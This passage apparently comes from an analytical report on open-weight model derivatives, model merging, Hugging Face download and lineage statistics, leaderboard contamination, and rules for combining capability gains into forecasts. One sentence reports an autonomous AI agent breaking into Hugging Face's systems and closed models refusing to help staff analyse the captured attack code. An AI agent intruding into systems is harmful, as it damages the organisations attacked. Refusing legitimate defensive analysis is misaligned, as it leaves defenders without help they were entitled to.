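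Tuning the settings takes more compute than merging once. He et al. tested 30 combinations of settings each for TIES and DARE, and for every combination they had to build a merged model and run it on validation problems. Two of the other methods they tested needed as much memory as full fine-tuning. The specialist models also have to be trained before they can be merged, and training several takes about as much compute as training one model on all of their data.

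### How close a merge comes to its specialists

He and colleagues started from four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion weights, each in a raw and a finished version. They fine-tuned every version separately on instruction following, maths, other languages, coding and safety, which gave 40 specialists, and then merged each set of five with each of eight methods. Their score is the merged model's result in each area divided by the specialist's result, averaged over the five areas. A score of 100% means the merged model matched its specialists on average.

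| Parent | Raw: plain average | Raw: best method | Finished: plain average | Finished: best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.4 | 76.9 | 89.9 | 91.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.0 | 80.7 | 94.4 | 98.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1 | 91.7 | 88.6 | 95.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 89.4 | 92.7 | 98.3 | 106.5 |

Larger parents lost less, probably because smaller models have less room for five skills at once. He et al. write that merges of the larger raw models consistently kept over 90%, but their own figures for Llama-3.1-8B range from 79% to 92% depending on the method. The best method also differed from row to row, so a user who picked one in advance would usually do a little worse than the table's figures.

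The finished parents look better partly because they could already do much of the specialists' work. A merge that kept nothing from the specialists would still get a high ratio if the parent was nearly as good. The 106.5% for Gemma-2-9B is an average, so the merge must have beaten the specialist in at least one of the five areas, but not necessarily in all of them.

Training one model on all the data generally worked better than merging in the five areas, although the merges kept more of the parent's general knowledge. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) found that merges of several specialists also fell short of a jointly trained model on customer-support tasks, and that going from three specialists to four did not raise the average score. *Why Do More Experts Fail?* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect such diminishing returns, at least for specialists made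 with LoRA. Merging is most useful when the specialists are public but their training data are not.

Laskar and colleagues had more success merging a single specialist with its own parent. An equal mix of the two repaired much of the damage that fine-tuning had done to other skills. Across three Qwen parents with 4 to 9 billion weights, scores on other tasks rose by 7 to 16 points on average, while scores on the specialist's own task changed by between −2.6 and +1.7 points. Merging takes almost no compute, so anyone who publishes a specialist model could try it.

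### Whether a merge beats all its ingredients

*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) most closely matches what outside developers do. The researchers took four open-weight parents with 3 to 8 billion weights and 12 public derivatives of each, which other people had made for various purposes. They merged random subsets of 2 to 12 derivatives, with 15 subsets for each size, and tested the merged models on 16 benchmarks.

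Of six methods, only task arithmetic reliably beat both the parent and the best single derivative, generally by less than 1% averaged over all the benchmarks. The largest gain on any one benchmark was 13%, from a different method, but that is the best of hundreds of combinations. TIES, another of the six, may have failed partly because of its settings. By the formula in the paper, merging 12 derivatives gave each one's changes a weight of 1/120, which leaves the merged model almost identical to its parent. Hitit and colleagues chose those settings after earlier tests, though, so larger weights presumably did no better.

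Gilestro got bigger gains by merging three specialists in list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic. On easy tasks, the merge of 7-billion-weight models answered 87% correctly overall, against 81% for the best specialist. But a specialist in arithmetic does badly on string puzzles, so a specialist's overall average is easy to beat. A user could also keep all three and send each question to the right one. On harder tasks, this got 50% correct, while the merge got 41%, no better than the best specialist.

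Repeated merging can make models worse. Gilestro had three lines of models learn a new skill in each of six rounds. Lines that merged with one another after every round fell from 65% to 27%, while lines that never merged finished at about 80%. Skipping any merge that lowered a line's validation score prevented the collapse but gave no advantage over never merging.

Klagges and colleagues at TNG, a German consulting company, produced the most useful merge of a large model. They combined two DeepSeek models, each with 671 billion weights: R1, which reasons at length, and V3-0324, which answers briefly. Both are mixture-of-experts models with the same parent. The team took the experts from R1 and everything else from V3-0324. The result, R1T-Chimera, scored about as well as R1 on a maths competition and a chat test while writing about 40% fewer tokens. This lowered the cost of an answer for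 anyone who could already run R1, but it did not raise the best score. The evidence for its performance is thin because the maths test has only 30 problems. Still, by late May 2025 one hosting service was processing nearly 5 billion tokens a day with the model. DeepSeek released a free update to R1 that same month.

### Merging inside a developer's own training

Developers also merge models before release. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes averaging the last six checkpoints, or saved copies, from pre-training. The average consistently outperformed each of the six and took almost no extra computation. According to He and colleagues, Meta averaged models trained with different settings for Llama 3, and Cohere merged separate specialists for Command A. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports small improvements in German from merging checkpoints,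 but the developers released the unmerged model. When a developer merges before release, the release-day score already includes the gain.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

In early 2024, merging looked far more powerful than these experiments suggest. On Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which put submitted models through the same public tests, merged models with 7 billion weights ranked above models ten times their size. A user pointed out in the leaderboard discussion *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets* that two popular fine-tuning datasets contained prompts from TruthfulQA, one of the leaderboard's tests. Hugging Face staff checked the suspect models, confirmed the contamination and began to flag and hide the contaminated models.

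Merging had spread the contamination, because people merged the highest scorers, which were often contaminated, and then merged the results. Another thread, *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, traced many leading merges back to one suspect model, Marcoroni-7B-v3, which its makers had already deleted. Its contamination was never proved. The user mlabonne, who had made several of the top merges, agreed that Hugging Face should flag them but thought they seemed better than uncontaminated models. Some users found them excellent for chat and fiction, so the gains were probably exaggerated but partly real.

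Hugging Face also hid merges from the default view, which gate369, in *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, called unfair to people who made good ones. In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all the tests because of saturation, contamination and errors in the old ones, as it explained in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. It also noted there that some top models had been through more than 20 rounds of fine-tuning or merging. The new top ten all came from companies such as Alibaba, Meta and Microsoft. This doesn't prove that merges had no real gains, because Hugging Face had begun with a hand-picked list of well-known models. The leaderboard closed in March 2025 after evaluating more than 11,000 models, according to a post by burtenshaw.

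Song and Zheng still cite the merges' top rankings as a sign that combining models produces abilities beyond those of the individual derivatives. The controlled experiments are much better evidence, and they suggest gains of about 1%.

### What merging adds to the floor

Once a maths specialist and a coding specialist are both public, their scores set the public capability floor in maths and coding. A merged model that keeps 90% of each one's ability is convenient, but it doesn't raise either floor.

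Merging could still help someone whose machine has memory for only one model. But if the specialists were made with LoRA, that person can keep one copy of the parent and swap in each specialist's small add-on. The case for merging is stronger with fully fine-tuned specialists, because each one needs as much memory as the parent.

A reasonable starting forecast is that merging public derivatives raises average scores by 0 to 1% beyond what the best derivative adds. R1T-Chimera is a reason to allow for an occasional larger fall in cost. Gains are hardest to estimate on tasks that need two skills at once, such as solving a maths problem posed in Thai, because there may be no single specialist model with both. The experiments above mostly scored each skill separately, so they could have missed such gains.

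## Counting derivatives and finding the ones that matter

Most of the gains described so far come from controlled experiments. To find out what outside developers have built from a release, an estimator can search for its derivatives on the Hugging Face Hub. The search begins with tens of thousands of files, many of them copies or trial runs that hardly anyone uses, and should narrow them to a few models worth testing against their parent.

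### How many derivatives there are

Alibaba's Qwen models have the most derivatives. In an August 2026 report, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's, according to a passage quoted by Constellation Research, a technology analysis firm. Qwen had 2.6 times as many as Meta, which puts Meta at about 58,000. Developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day over the first seven months of the year.

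Other counts of the Qwen family differ a great deal, mostly because people count different things.

| Published | Qwen derivatives | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | over 113,000 | models built on a Qwen model |
| March 2026 | over 200,000 | all models with a Qwen tag |
| August 2026 | 151,448 | Qwen-based derivatives on the Hub |
| August 2026 | over 300,000 | Alibaba's own figure |
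| end of November 2026 | over 170,000 | derivatives built on Qwen |

The March figures come from Hugging Face's spring report (2026). Alibaba gave its figure in an emailed statement to Fortune (2026). It may have counted every tagged model, or included ModelScope, its own distribution site. Hub statistics leave out ModelScope, as TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* points out. The November figure is from Hugging Face's autumn report, as described in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account. It fits the earlier pace, since 108 days at 180 to 210 a day would take the August count to between 171,000 and 174,000.

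Very few of the Hub's models get much use. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, lists 2.96 million public models, of which about 44,000 (1.5%) account for 99.2% of downloads. Models with under 1 billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads, and models with over 100 billion account for 1%.

### Reading a family tree

Someone who uploads a derivative can name its parent in a label called base_model. The label also gives the type of derivative: fine-tune, quantized copy, merge or adapter (a small add-on such as a LoRA correction). Following the labels from parent to child produces a family tree.

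*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) is the largest study of these trees and covers the labels and descriptions of 1.86 million models. One of its examples is IBM's Granite 3.1, whose tree holds 147 models over five generations. Granite 3.1 has 18 direct children, of which 5 are fine-tunes and 13 are quantized copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, have children. Anyone looking for higher-scoring models could set aside the 13 copies and start with the 5 fine-tunes and their descendants.

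Laufer and colleagues also treated each model's labels like DNA and measured how similar related models were. Two fine-tunes of the same parent were more alike, on average, than a fine-tune and its parent, which means that fine-tuners tend to make the same changes. Licences drifted from restrictive to permissive, supported languages narrowed towards English, and model descriptions, known as model cards, became shorter and relied more on templates. Part of the resemblance probably comes from popular training software that fills in the same text for everyone.

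The study compared descriptions of models, so it can't show whether a fifth-generation model solves more problems than its ancestor. The ten largest families grew along an S-curve, slowly at first, then fast, then levelling off. That curve could be used to estimate how many derivatives are still to come, but the best score might level off long before or long after the number of uploads does.

Missing labels are a problem for any survey of this kind. *Exploring the Carbon Footprint of Hugging Face's ML Models* (2023) found that almost 30% of the Hub's models had no tags, and in later data, Laufer and colleagues found that a third had no model card. Existing labels can also hide a model's origins. Unsloth is the third-largest source of derivatives on the Hub, after Qwen and Google, although it mainly publishes quantized and ready-to-train versions of other companies' models. A developer who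 fine-tunes Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model may list that copy as the parent, and a count of Qwen's direct children would then miss the new model.

Comparing models' weights can fill some of these gaps. Two models with the same design and nearly the same weights are almost certainly related. Laufer and colleagues cite earlier research in which models with larger weights tended to sit higher in the family tree, which hints at which of the two came first. No method will find derivatives that stay private, such as Cursor's Composer models.

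### What popularity measures

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used Hugging Face's internal records to study downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped every model with fewer than 200 total downloads. That left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

This cleaning matters because programs download models too. vLLM, a program for running models, downloads a small 2022 model called OPT-125M every time its automated tests run, and hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. According to The AI Wire, users and programs downloaded all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small text-matching model, 1.55 billion times in seven months of 2026. That equals 70% of the cleaned total for all 851,000 models over five years. To exclude more of this traffic, Longpre and colleagues counted only downloads within a year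 of a model's creation in some of their analyses.

Download figures from different sources are hard to compare. The AI Wire reports that 85.6% of the Hub's models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, which leaves about 426,000 with at least 200. Longpre and colleagues found twice as many such models a year earlier, using a stricter count, so the two counts must use different definitions. According to Hugging Face's spring report, the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6% of all downloads. Longpre and colleagues give the same percentage for 2,875 models, each of which was among the top 200 in at least one week, so Hugging Face seems to have misread their figure.

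The clearest finding about derivatives is that repackaging has grown. LM Studio Community, Comfy and MLX Community, which mainly convert other people's models into convenient formats, received over 22% of recent downloads. Quantized models rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025, while merged models fell from 3.8% to 1.3%. This is good evidence that more people can run existing models, often on cheaper machines, but it is no evidence that those models score higher.

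Longpre and colleagues also had trained annotators examine the 2,875 leading models by hand. Models made by ordinary fine-tuning accounted for 21% of downloads, but this figure is a poor measure of outsiders' contribution because the annotators were instructed to count a model as derived if it started from another model's weights. That would include a developer's finished model tuned from its own raw one.

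*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), the third large study, covers about 1,500 leading language models up to March 2026. Its rules for counting derivatives are the most useful of the three. It counts a derivative only if the parent is on its list of models and the derivative has more than five downloads, and it excludes copies in the GGUF and MLX formats, which people use to run models at home. By these rules, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Llama's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. A wave of spam uploads still got through the filter and distorted the figures for June 2024.

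Lambert and Brand report performance, using a chat ranking and an index of benchmark scores, but only for the best open model from each region. None of the three studies tested derivatives against their parent models.

The number of derivatives a model has can be a poor guide to its ability, as DeepSeek shows. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* lists about 6,000 derivatives of DeepSeek models, against 113,000 for Qwen. Yet Lambert and Brand found that two DeepSeek models handled up to 75.6% of the open-model text processed in June 2025 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Few people can fine-tune DeepSeek's main models, whereas Qwen comes in sizes that fit on a single graphics card. A high derivative count mostly shows that a model is cheap and convenient to modify. Outside developers make the fewest attempts on the strongest open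 models, where an improvement would be most likely to raise the level of capability available to everyone.

### Narrowing the list

A survey of one release could go through these steps:

1. List every version the developer published, including the finished ones, and fix a closing date.
2. Follow the base_model labels downwards, including the children of repackaged copies.
3. Sort the results by type. Quantized copies belong in an estimate of running costs, and fine-tunes, adapters and merges in an estimate of scores.
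4. Remove duplicates. Exact copies have identical file fingerprints. Converted copies don't, so the surveyor has to compare names, parents and cards, or the weights themselves.
5. Keep the models whose card or linked paper reports a gain over the parent.
6. Run each of these and its parent under the same conditions, on questions written after the derivative's training data.

Step 3 alone removes many derivatives. The August report counted 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, only 54 of them published by Qwen. If the total of 151,448 includes these conversions, removing them leaves about 123,000 derivatives, many of which are copies in other formats.

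A copy can be valuable without being better than the original. The AI Wire describes how an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff tried closed models, which refused to analyse the captured attack code, so the staff finished the work with a quantized copy of GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

Dropping models with few downloads would shorten the list further and remove junk, but it would also remove a good model that someone uploaded last week. Keeping only models whose uploaders state a gain is safer, though it would also miss some good models, because many uploaders write little or nothing. The median model card is 238 words long, and Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's card tends to be shorter than its parent's.

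A random sample can check for better models that step 5 missed. If a surveyor tests 300 of the discarded models and none beats its parent, the share of better models is probably below 1%, because the 95% upper limit after *n* tests with no successes is about 3/*n*. But 1% of 123,000 is more than 1,200 models. Sampling can show that the typical derivative adds nothing, but the floor depends on the best derivative, which the sample may miss.

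Testing many derivatives and reporting the best score tends to overstate the improvement. On a benchmark of 500 problems, the score of a model that solves half of them has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If a surveyor tests 100 derivatives that are all exactly as good as their parent, and the errors are independent, the highest score will be about 5.6 points too high on average. The surveyor should therefore retest the top scorer on new questions and report only the second score.

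Reading research papers may be quicker than searching the Hub. The derivatives with well-measured gains in earlier sections, such as s1-32B, SERA and VibeThinker-3B, all came from teams that wrote up their results. Many model labels link to a paper, so the surveyor can also filter for those. Curated lists also help. By September 2026, Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* had picked out 817 notable open models from 270 organisations, about one for every 3,600 models on the Hub. The list includes entirely new models, so the surveyor can also use it to check quickly whether a newer parent has already overtaken every derivative of the old one.

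### Derivatives of derivatives

If developers improve one another's derivatives, gains could accumulate faster than any single team could manage. There is some evidence that such chains exist. Granite's tree has five generations. Among the 2,875 models that Longpre and colleagues examined, those with two or more rounds of modification accounted for 7% of downloads, and the second round was usually further training.

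The evidence that chains of derivatives make models better is much weaker. Each step in a family tree may improve the model, change its format or make it worse. A quantized version of a fine-tune, for example, is two generations from the original but probably no better than the fine-tune. Repeated merging spread contamination on the Open LLM Leaderboard and made Gilestro's models worse.

Chains also have little time to form. Hugging Face puts the average period of active interest in a new open model at about six weeks, but research continues for longer. Alibaba released Qwen3-32B in April 2025, and the SERA team published its work on the model in 2026. A survey of the model's derivatives two months after release would have missed SERA's work.

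According to The AI Wire, most of the open models with more than 100 billion weights that American organisations released between January and August 2026 were built on Chinese models. So Cursor was far from alone in starting with a Chinese model, and American groups with large budgets apparently found this cheaper or faster than pre-training their own.

AMD and NVIDIA published the most new open models in that period, more than 200 each, but how much they added is less clear. According to the summary, they use open models to show off their chips. Many of those releases may be existing models that the companies quantized or converted for their own hardware. Separating these from models with substantial extra training would require the same sorting as for hobbyists' uploads, and the summary includes no scores.

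### Recipes that carry over to the next parent

A derivative usually loses its value when a better parent model appears, but the data, code and methods used to make it can remain useful. Outsiders could reuse them to improve each new release sooner after publication.

One way to measure this is the carry-over of a recipe:

c = (gain on the new parent) / (gain on the old parent)

Suppose a recipe raised an old model's score from 30 to 45, and a new model scores 45 without it. The recipe would raise the new model's score to 60 if *c* is 1, but only to 48 if *c* is 0.2, a gain of 3 points instead of 15.

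The recipes in earlier sections give very different values of *c*. For SWE-smith, *c* was close to zero between Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B. Akgül and colleagues' training method improved the weaker Mistral-7B less than half as much as Qwen2.5-32B, which suggests that some recipes work better on stronger parents. Lewis's memory scaffold, by contrast, helped every model tested.

Carry-over can be low because the developer has already used the published recipe in the new release. In that case outsiders have still helped improve the model, but the improvement appears in the developer's release-day score, so a survey of derivatives would not count it as their contribution.

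Datasets are easier to reuse than finished models because a developer can train any parent on them. Anyone can train a parent newer than the SERA team's published trajectories on that data, without paying for the teacher again. But a new parent that is already better than the teacher at coding may improve little from this training.

Tools seem to carry over best to later models. The August report found that the number of models on the Hub labelled for GGUF grew by 464% in seven months, compared with 16% for those labelled for Transformers, Hugging Face's own library. GGUF versions now exist for models with up to about 2.8 trillion weights. Once the conversion software supports a new design, people can compress every later model with that design, so the cost of running a model may fall within days of its release, long before anyone has trained a better version.

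A run like SERA's costs about $3,000, so a tester could apply several published recipes to a new model of similar size in the first weeks after its release and measure what each one adds, rather than guess how much of their earlier gains will carry over.

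## Combining gains and projecting them over time

A survey of an open-weight model's derivatives and scaffolds produces a list of separate gains. Forecasting what people could do with the model a year later requires combining those gains into a total and estimating how that total will grow.

### Why gains don't simply multiply

Davidson and colleagues suspected that the combined gain from several enhancements is much lower than the product of their individual compute-equivalent gains (CEGs), because multiplying even a few of the CEGs in their survey soon gives absurd results. For example, if fine-tuning is equivalent to five times the training compute and voting among answers is equivalent to twice, the two together might be equivalent to much less than ten times. Two enhancements can correct the same mistakes, so the second adds less. The researchers couldn't measure the shortfall because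 few studies had tested enhancements both separately and together.

An experiment in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) comes close. AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming competitions, writes many programs for each problem, discards those that fail the problem's example tests and submits ten of the rest. The experiment started with a plain model of 1 billion weights and added six enhancements one at a time. The table shows the percentage of problems solved for different numbers of programs written per problem.

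| Added so far | 1,000 programs | 100,000 programs | 1 million programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.7 | 15.2 | 19.6 |
| Practice at filling in hidden words | 6.6 | 17.0 | 20.7 |
| Tempering, which sharpens the model's predictions | 7.7 | 18.7 | 21.9 |
| Labels for problem type and difficulty | 6.8 | 19.3 | 22.4 |
| Labels for right and wrong solutions | 10.6 | 20.2 | 23.2 |
| GOLD, which favours words the model already finds likely | 12.4 | 21.5 | 24.2 |
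| Clustering, which submits programs that behave differently | 12.2 | 24.1 | 28.4 |

With 1,000 programs, three of the six enhancements gave no gain or made the model slightly worse, but all six helped with 100,000. Clustering was useless with 1,000 programs but was the most valuable step with a million, when there were far more candidates to choose from. So the gain from an enhancement depends on the number of programs as well as on what is already in place.

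Davidson and colleagues noticed that a model with 300 million weights and all six additions solved 7.5% of the problems, more than the plain model, which had taken about six times as much compute to train. The six additions together therefore have a CEG a little above 6. If each had been worth 5, the low end of the survey's typical range, multiplying them would have given 15,625.

The same table also contains a combination that worked well. Raising the number of programs from 1,000 to a million added 12.9 points to the plain model, and the five training changes, without clustering, added 5.7 points at 1,000 programs. The model with both gained 17.5 points, close to the 18.6 expected from adding the two gains. Adding points amounts to multiplying CEGs if scores rise in a straight line with each tenfold increase in training compute, as AlphaCode's roughly did. Better training and more attempts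 improve scores in different ways, so their gains overlapped very little.

The gains from two ways of teaching a model the same skill don't always add up. On AIME 2024, Alibaba's finished Qwen2.5-32B scored 26.7%, and the version that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored 72.6%. *ReTool* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach the finished Qwen model to run code while reasoning, which raised its score to 67.0%. With the same training, DeepSeek's distilled version scored 72.5%, no better than with distillation alone.

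In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a draft posted in March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos found a case in which CEGs seemed to multiply in full. On the question-answering test HotpotQA, they put the ReAct loop's gain at 4 and the LATS agent's at 400. Multiplying these gives 1,600, and they got about 1,848 for the two together. The figures were almost bound to be close, because the 400 comes from LATS's 39-point lead over ReAct and so is already a gain on top of ReAct. Adding ReAct's 9-point lead over a plain prompt gives 48 points, and the 49 points behind the 1,848 seem to be LATS's lead over a plain prompt, measured directly.

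### Three combination rules

Lifland and colleagues sort the gains from largest to smallest and let each later one count for less:

total = C₁ × C₂^m × C₃^(m²) × C₄^(m³) …

The number *m* sets how well the enhancements combine. They chose 0.6, which they call arbitrary, partly because of the HotpotQA result. An estimator who doesn't know *m* can use three values:

- **Low**, *m* = 0: only the largest gain counts.
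- **Middle**, *m* = 0.6: the others count for progressively less.
- **High**, *m* = 1: all the gains multiply.

Suppose separate tests of a new model put fine-tuning at 4, voting among several answers at 2 and a better scaffold at 1.5. Suppose also that the model scores 50 and would gain 15 points from ten times the training compute.

| Rule | Calculation | Total CEG | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 4 | 59 |
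| Middle | 4 × 2^0.6 × 1.5^0.36 | 7 | 63 |
| High | 4 × 2 × 1.5 | 12 | 66 |

The choice of rule for combining gains changes the forecast by only 7 points when there are a few modest gains, but by far more when there are many large ones.

Minerva, Google's fine-tuned maths model, allows a rough check of these rules. On the GSM8K word problems, Davidson and colleagues put the gain from fine-tuning at about 5 and the gain from fine-tuning with majority voting at about 6. Lifland and colleagues put the gain from voting alone at about 1.7 on the same test, using older models. For the combined gain, the low rule gives 5, the middle rule 6.9 and the high rule 8.5. The measured 6 falls between the low and middle rules, but all these figures are rounded, so this check can't determine the value of *m*.

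The high rule suits enhancements that act at different stages, such as better training and more attempts, while the low rule suits repeated training in one skill. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), which retested models under uniform conditions, gives another example of repeated training. DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-weight Qwen model scored 52.3% (±6.3 points) on AIME 2024. After another team trained it further with RL, it scored 53.0% (±4.8 points).

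Compute requirements also have to be combined, and they usually do multiply. By the 2023 survey's figures, running the LATS agent 100 times and having a verifier rate every result could take 80 × 200 = 16,000 times as much compute as one plain answer. If that exceeds the budget *B* in the definition of the public capability floor, the combination doesn't count towards the floor, however well it scores.

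### Gains made once and gains that keep growing

Some enhancements improve little after the first day. Davidson and colleagues suggest that majority voting and picking the best of several answers may be one-time gains, because the techniques are obvious and there may not be a much better way to choose among answers. An estimator can count these gains on release day and assume no growth afterwards, although users may still spend more on attempts as computing gets cheaper.

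Training data keeps improving. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) fine-tuned one parent, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, on three sets of programming tasks, using the same method and the same teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, each time. The parent solved 22.0% of SWE-bench Verified.

| Training tasks | Source | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym (December 2024) | 2,400 tasks from 11 real projects | 54.8 |
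| SWE-smith (2025) | 50,000 synthetic tasks | 54.6 |
| Scale-SWE (February 2026) | 100,000 tasks from 5,200 real projects | 64.0 |

The newer data accounted for about 9 points. The number of tasks alone didn't explain this, since SWE-smith has 20 times as many tasks as SWE-Gym and did no better. But the oldest data added almost 33 points when DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the worked solutions. Part of what looks like outsiders' progress therefore comes from newer open models used as teachers, and those models often outperform the derivatives they help train. DeepSeek-V3.2 itself scored 73.1%.

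RL methods improve as well. *DAPO* (2025) reports that a plain version of GRPO brought the raw Qwen2.5-32B model to 30% on AIME 2024. Five successive changes raised this to 36, 38, 41, 42 and 50%. The last change, which skips problems where every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, added the most, so there was no sign of diminishing returns by that point. The supply of tasks that a program can check can also keep growing, as it did at Cursor.

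### A forecast of tenfold a year

Lifland and colleagues tried to turn such gains into a yearly rate for risk assessments by SaferAI, which wanted to know how dangerous a model might become after its weights were released or stolen. They counted only enhancements that used at most 10% of the original training compute and at most 100 times the compute per answer. Cursor's training of Kimi K2.5 would far exceed the training limit.

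Their method had four steps:

1. Collect CEGs for enhancements published between May 2020 and October 2023, mostly from the survey by Davidson and colleagues.
2. Cut each one down to an "average task". They cut WebGPT's gain from 20 to 8, for example, because browsing helps mostly with answering questions.
3. Combine the gains within each of five categories, using a guess at how much each new technique overlaps with the older ones.
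4. Combine the categories with the formula above and fit a line through the totals over time.

With *m* at 0.6, the total grew about tenfold a year. With *m* at 0.3 it grew about fourfold, and with 0.8 about fortyfold.

The final category totals were 169 for training data, 161 for choosing among answers, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolds and 16 for tools. The formula combines these into a total of about 45,000, while simply multiplying them gives about 860 million. Even the smaller total is hard to believe, because it would make GPT-3 equivalent to a model trained with 1.4 × 10^28 operations, 28 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

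Lifland and colleagues cautioned against taking the slope too seriously and concluded that current data was insufficient. Their gains came from different models, but the forecast was for a single model with fixed weights. Compute spent on enhancements was also rising during those years, which accounted for some of the growth. They expected diminishing returns on any one model, and noted that no enhancement would plausibly make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. They mainly recommended running experiments on combinations of enhancements and forecasting scores directly instead of CEGs.

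The tenfold rate is also too high for a finished model in 2026 because, like the 2023 survey, it counts gains that developers now build in before release. Epoch AI's estimate implies that reasoning training is worth a full year of growth at that rate, and most of that gain now comes before release.

More than two years after the forecast, researchers were still asking for the missing measurements. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call for work on the current and future difference between a base model and its enhanced versions. They think gains from more compute per answer are the easiest to forecast because they tend to follow regular curves. Gains from scaffolds and fine-tuning for narrow uses are harder to extrapolate.

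### One set of weights over time

Another way to get a growth rate is to track successive derivatives of one parent model on one benchmark. Qwen2.5-32B, which Alibaba released in September 2024, is a good candidate because many teams trained it further. The table covers the finished model and versions made from either the raw or the finished weights. The last column shows the best score so far, which is what matters for the floor.

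| Date | Model | Main method | AIME 2024 | Best so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Alibaba's finished model | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba's reasoning training | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| January 2025 | Sky-T1 | distillation | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| January 2025 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| Early 2025 | s1-32B | 1,000 examples and forced longer reasoning | 56.7 | 72.6 |
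| March 2025 | DAPO | RL | 50 | 72.6 |
| April 2025 | ReTool | RL with a code tool | 67.0 | 72.6 |
| April 2025 | ReTool on R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | distillation, then RL | 72.5 | 72.6 |

The score rose 46 points in four months, and no later entry in the table beat the score reached by then. Alibaba's finished QwQ-32B, released in March 2025, probably would have, but these sources don't include it. Still, extending a straight line through the first four months would have given a perfect score by April.

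Small differences between rows mean little. Most of the scores come from the teams that made the models, which used different settings, and a test of 30 problems is noisy. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), repeated runs of one reasoning model, apparently R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, scored from 60% to 80%. *ReTool* reduced this noise by averaging 32 runs.

The jump to the seventies was probably not memorisation. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) retested a smaller model from the same family, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, along with DeepSeek's distilled version of it. The parent scored 1.9%, 0.8% and 0.2% on AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026, while the distilled version scored 46.5%, 37.9% and 43.1%. The distilled version came out a year before the 2026 problems existed, so it can't have been trained on them. The parent is a base model, so ordinary post-training would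 have produced part of the gain.

The better scores require more computing. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists what appear to be average answer lengths on AIME 2024 of 1,165 tokens for Qwen2.5-32B, 6,627 for the DAPO model and 10,979 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The distilled model therefore needs about nine times as much computing per problem as Qwen2.5-32B. A user limited to 1,000 tokens per answer would have seen much less growth than the table suggests.

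Whether these derivatives raised the public capability floor also depends on the user's machine. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the teacher model, whose weights DeepSeek also published, scored 79.8% on the same test. The 32-billion-weight student was a large improvement for someone with a single 24 GB graphics card, but not for anyone who could run the 671-billion-weight teacher.

### When a newer release takes over

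Because the floor is a maximum, an older model's improvement counts only while it beats everything else that the same budget can run. Its contribution at a given date is

max(0, best score of the old model's derivatives − best score of any other public model at that budget)

*Immersion in the GitHub Universe* collects SWE-bench Verified scores that show this happening to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the coding model in the same Qwen family. The table lists its derivatives alongside two newer releases of about the same size.

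| Date | Model | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | SWE-Gym-32B | derivative | 20.6 |
| April 2025 | R2E-Gym-32B | derivative | 34.4 |
| June 2025 | Skywork-SWE-32B | derivative | 47.9 |
| July 2025 | Qwen3-Coder-30B | new release | 51.6 |
| September 2025 | SWE-Mirror-LM-32B | derivative | 52.2 |
| January 2026 | GLM-4.7-Flash | new release | 59.2 |

Outsiders raised the old model's score by 31.6 points in nine months, and the climb was far steadier than on AIME. By the end, though, the best derivative led Alibaba's own newer model by only 0.6 points, or three problems out of 500. The newer model was probably also faster, since it uses only a small part of its weights for each token. The list leaves out many models of similar size, and one of them may have overtaken the derivatives sooner.

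A new release doesn't always score higher than other available models. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from April 2025, scored 22.0%, well below R2E-Gym-32B from the same month. It became useful for this kind of work after outside developers trained it, and training on the Scale-SWE data raised its score to 64.0% in February 2026. That was higher than GLM-4.7-Flash's score, but Mistral's Devstral-Small-2 had already reached 68% with a context window of similar length.

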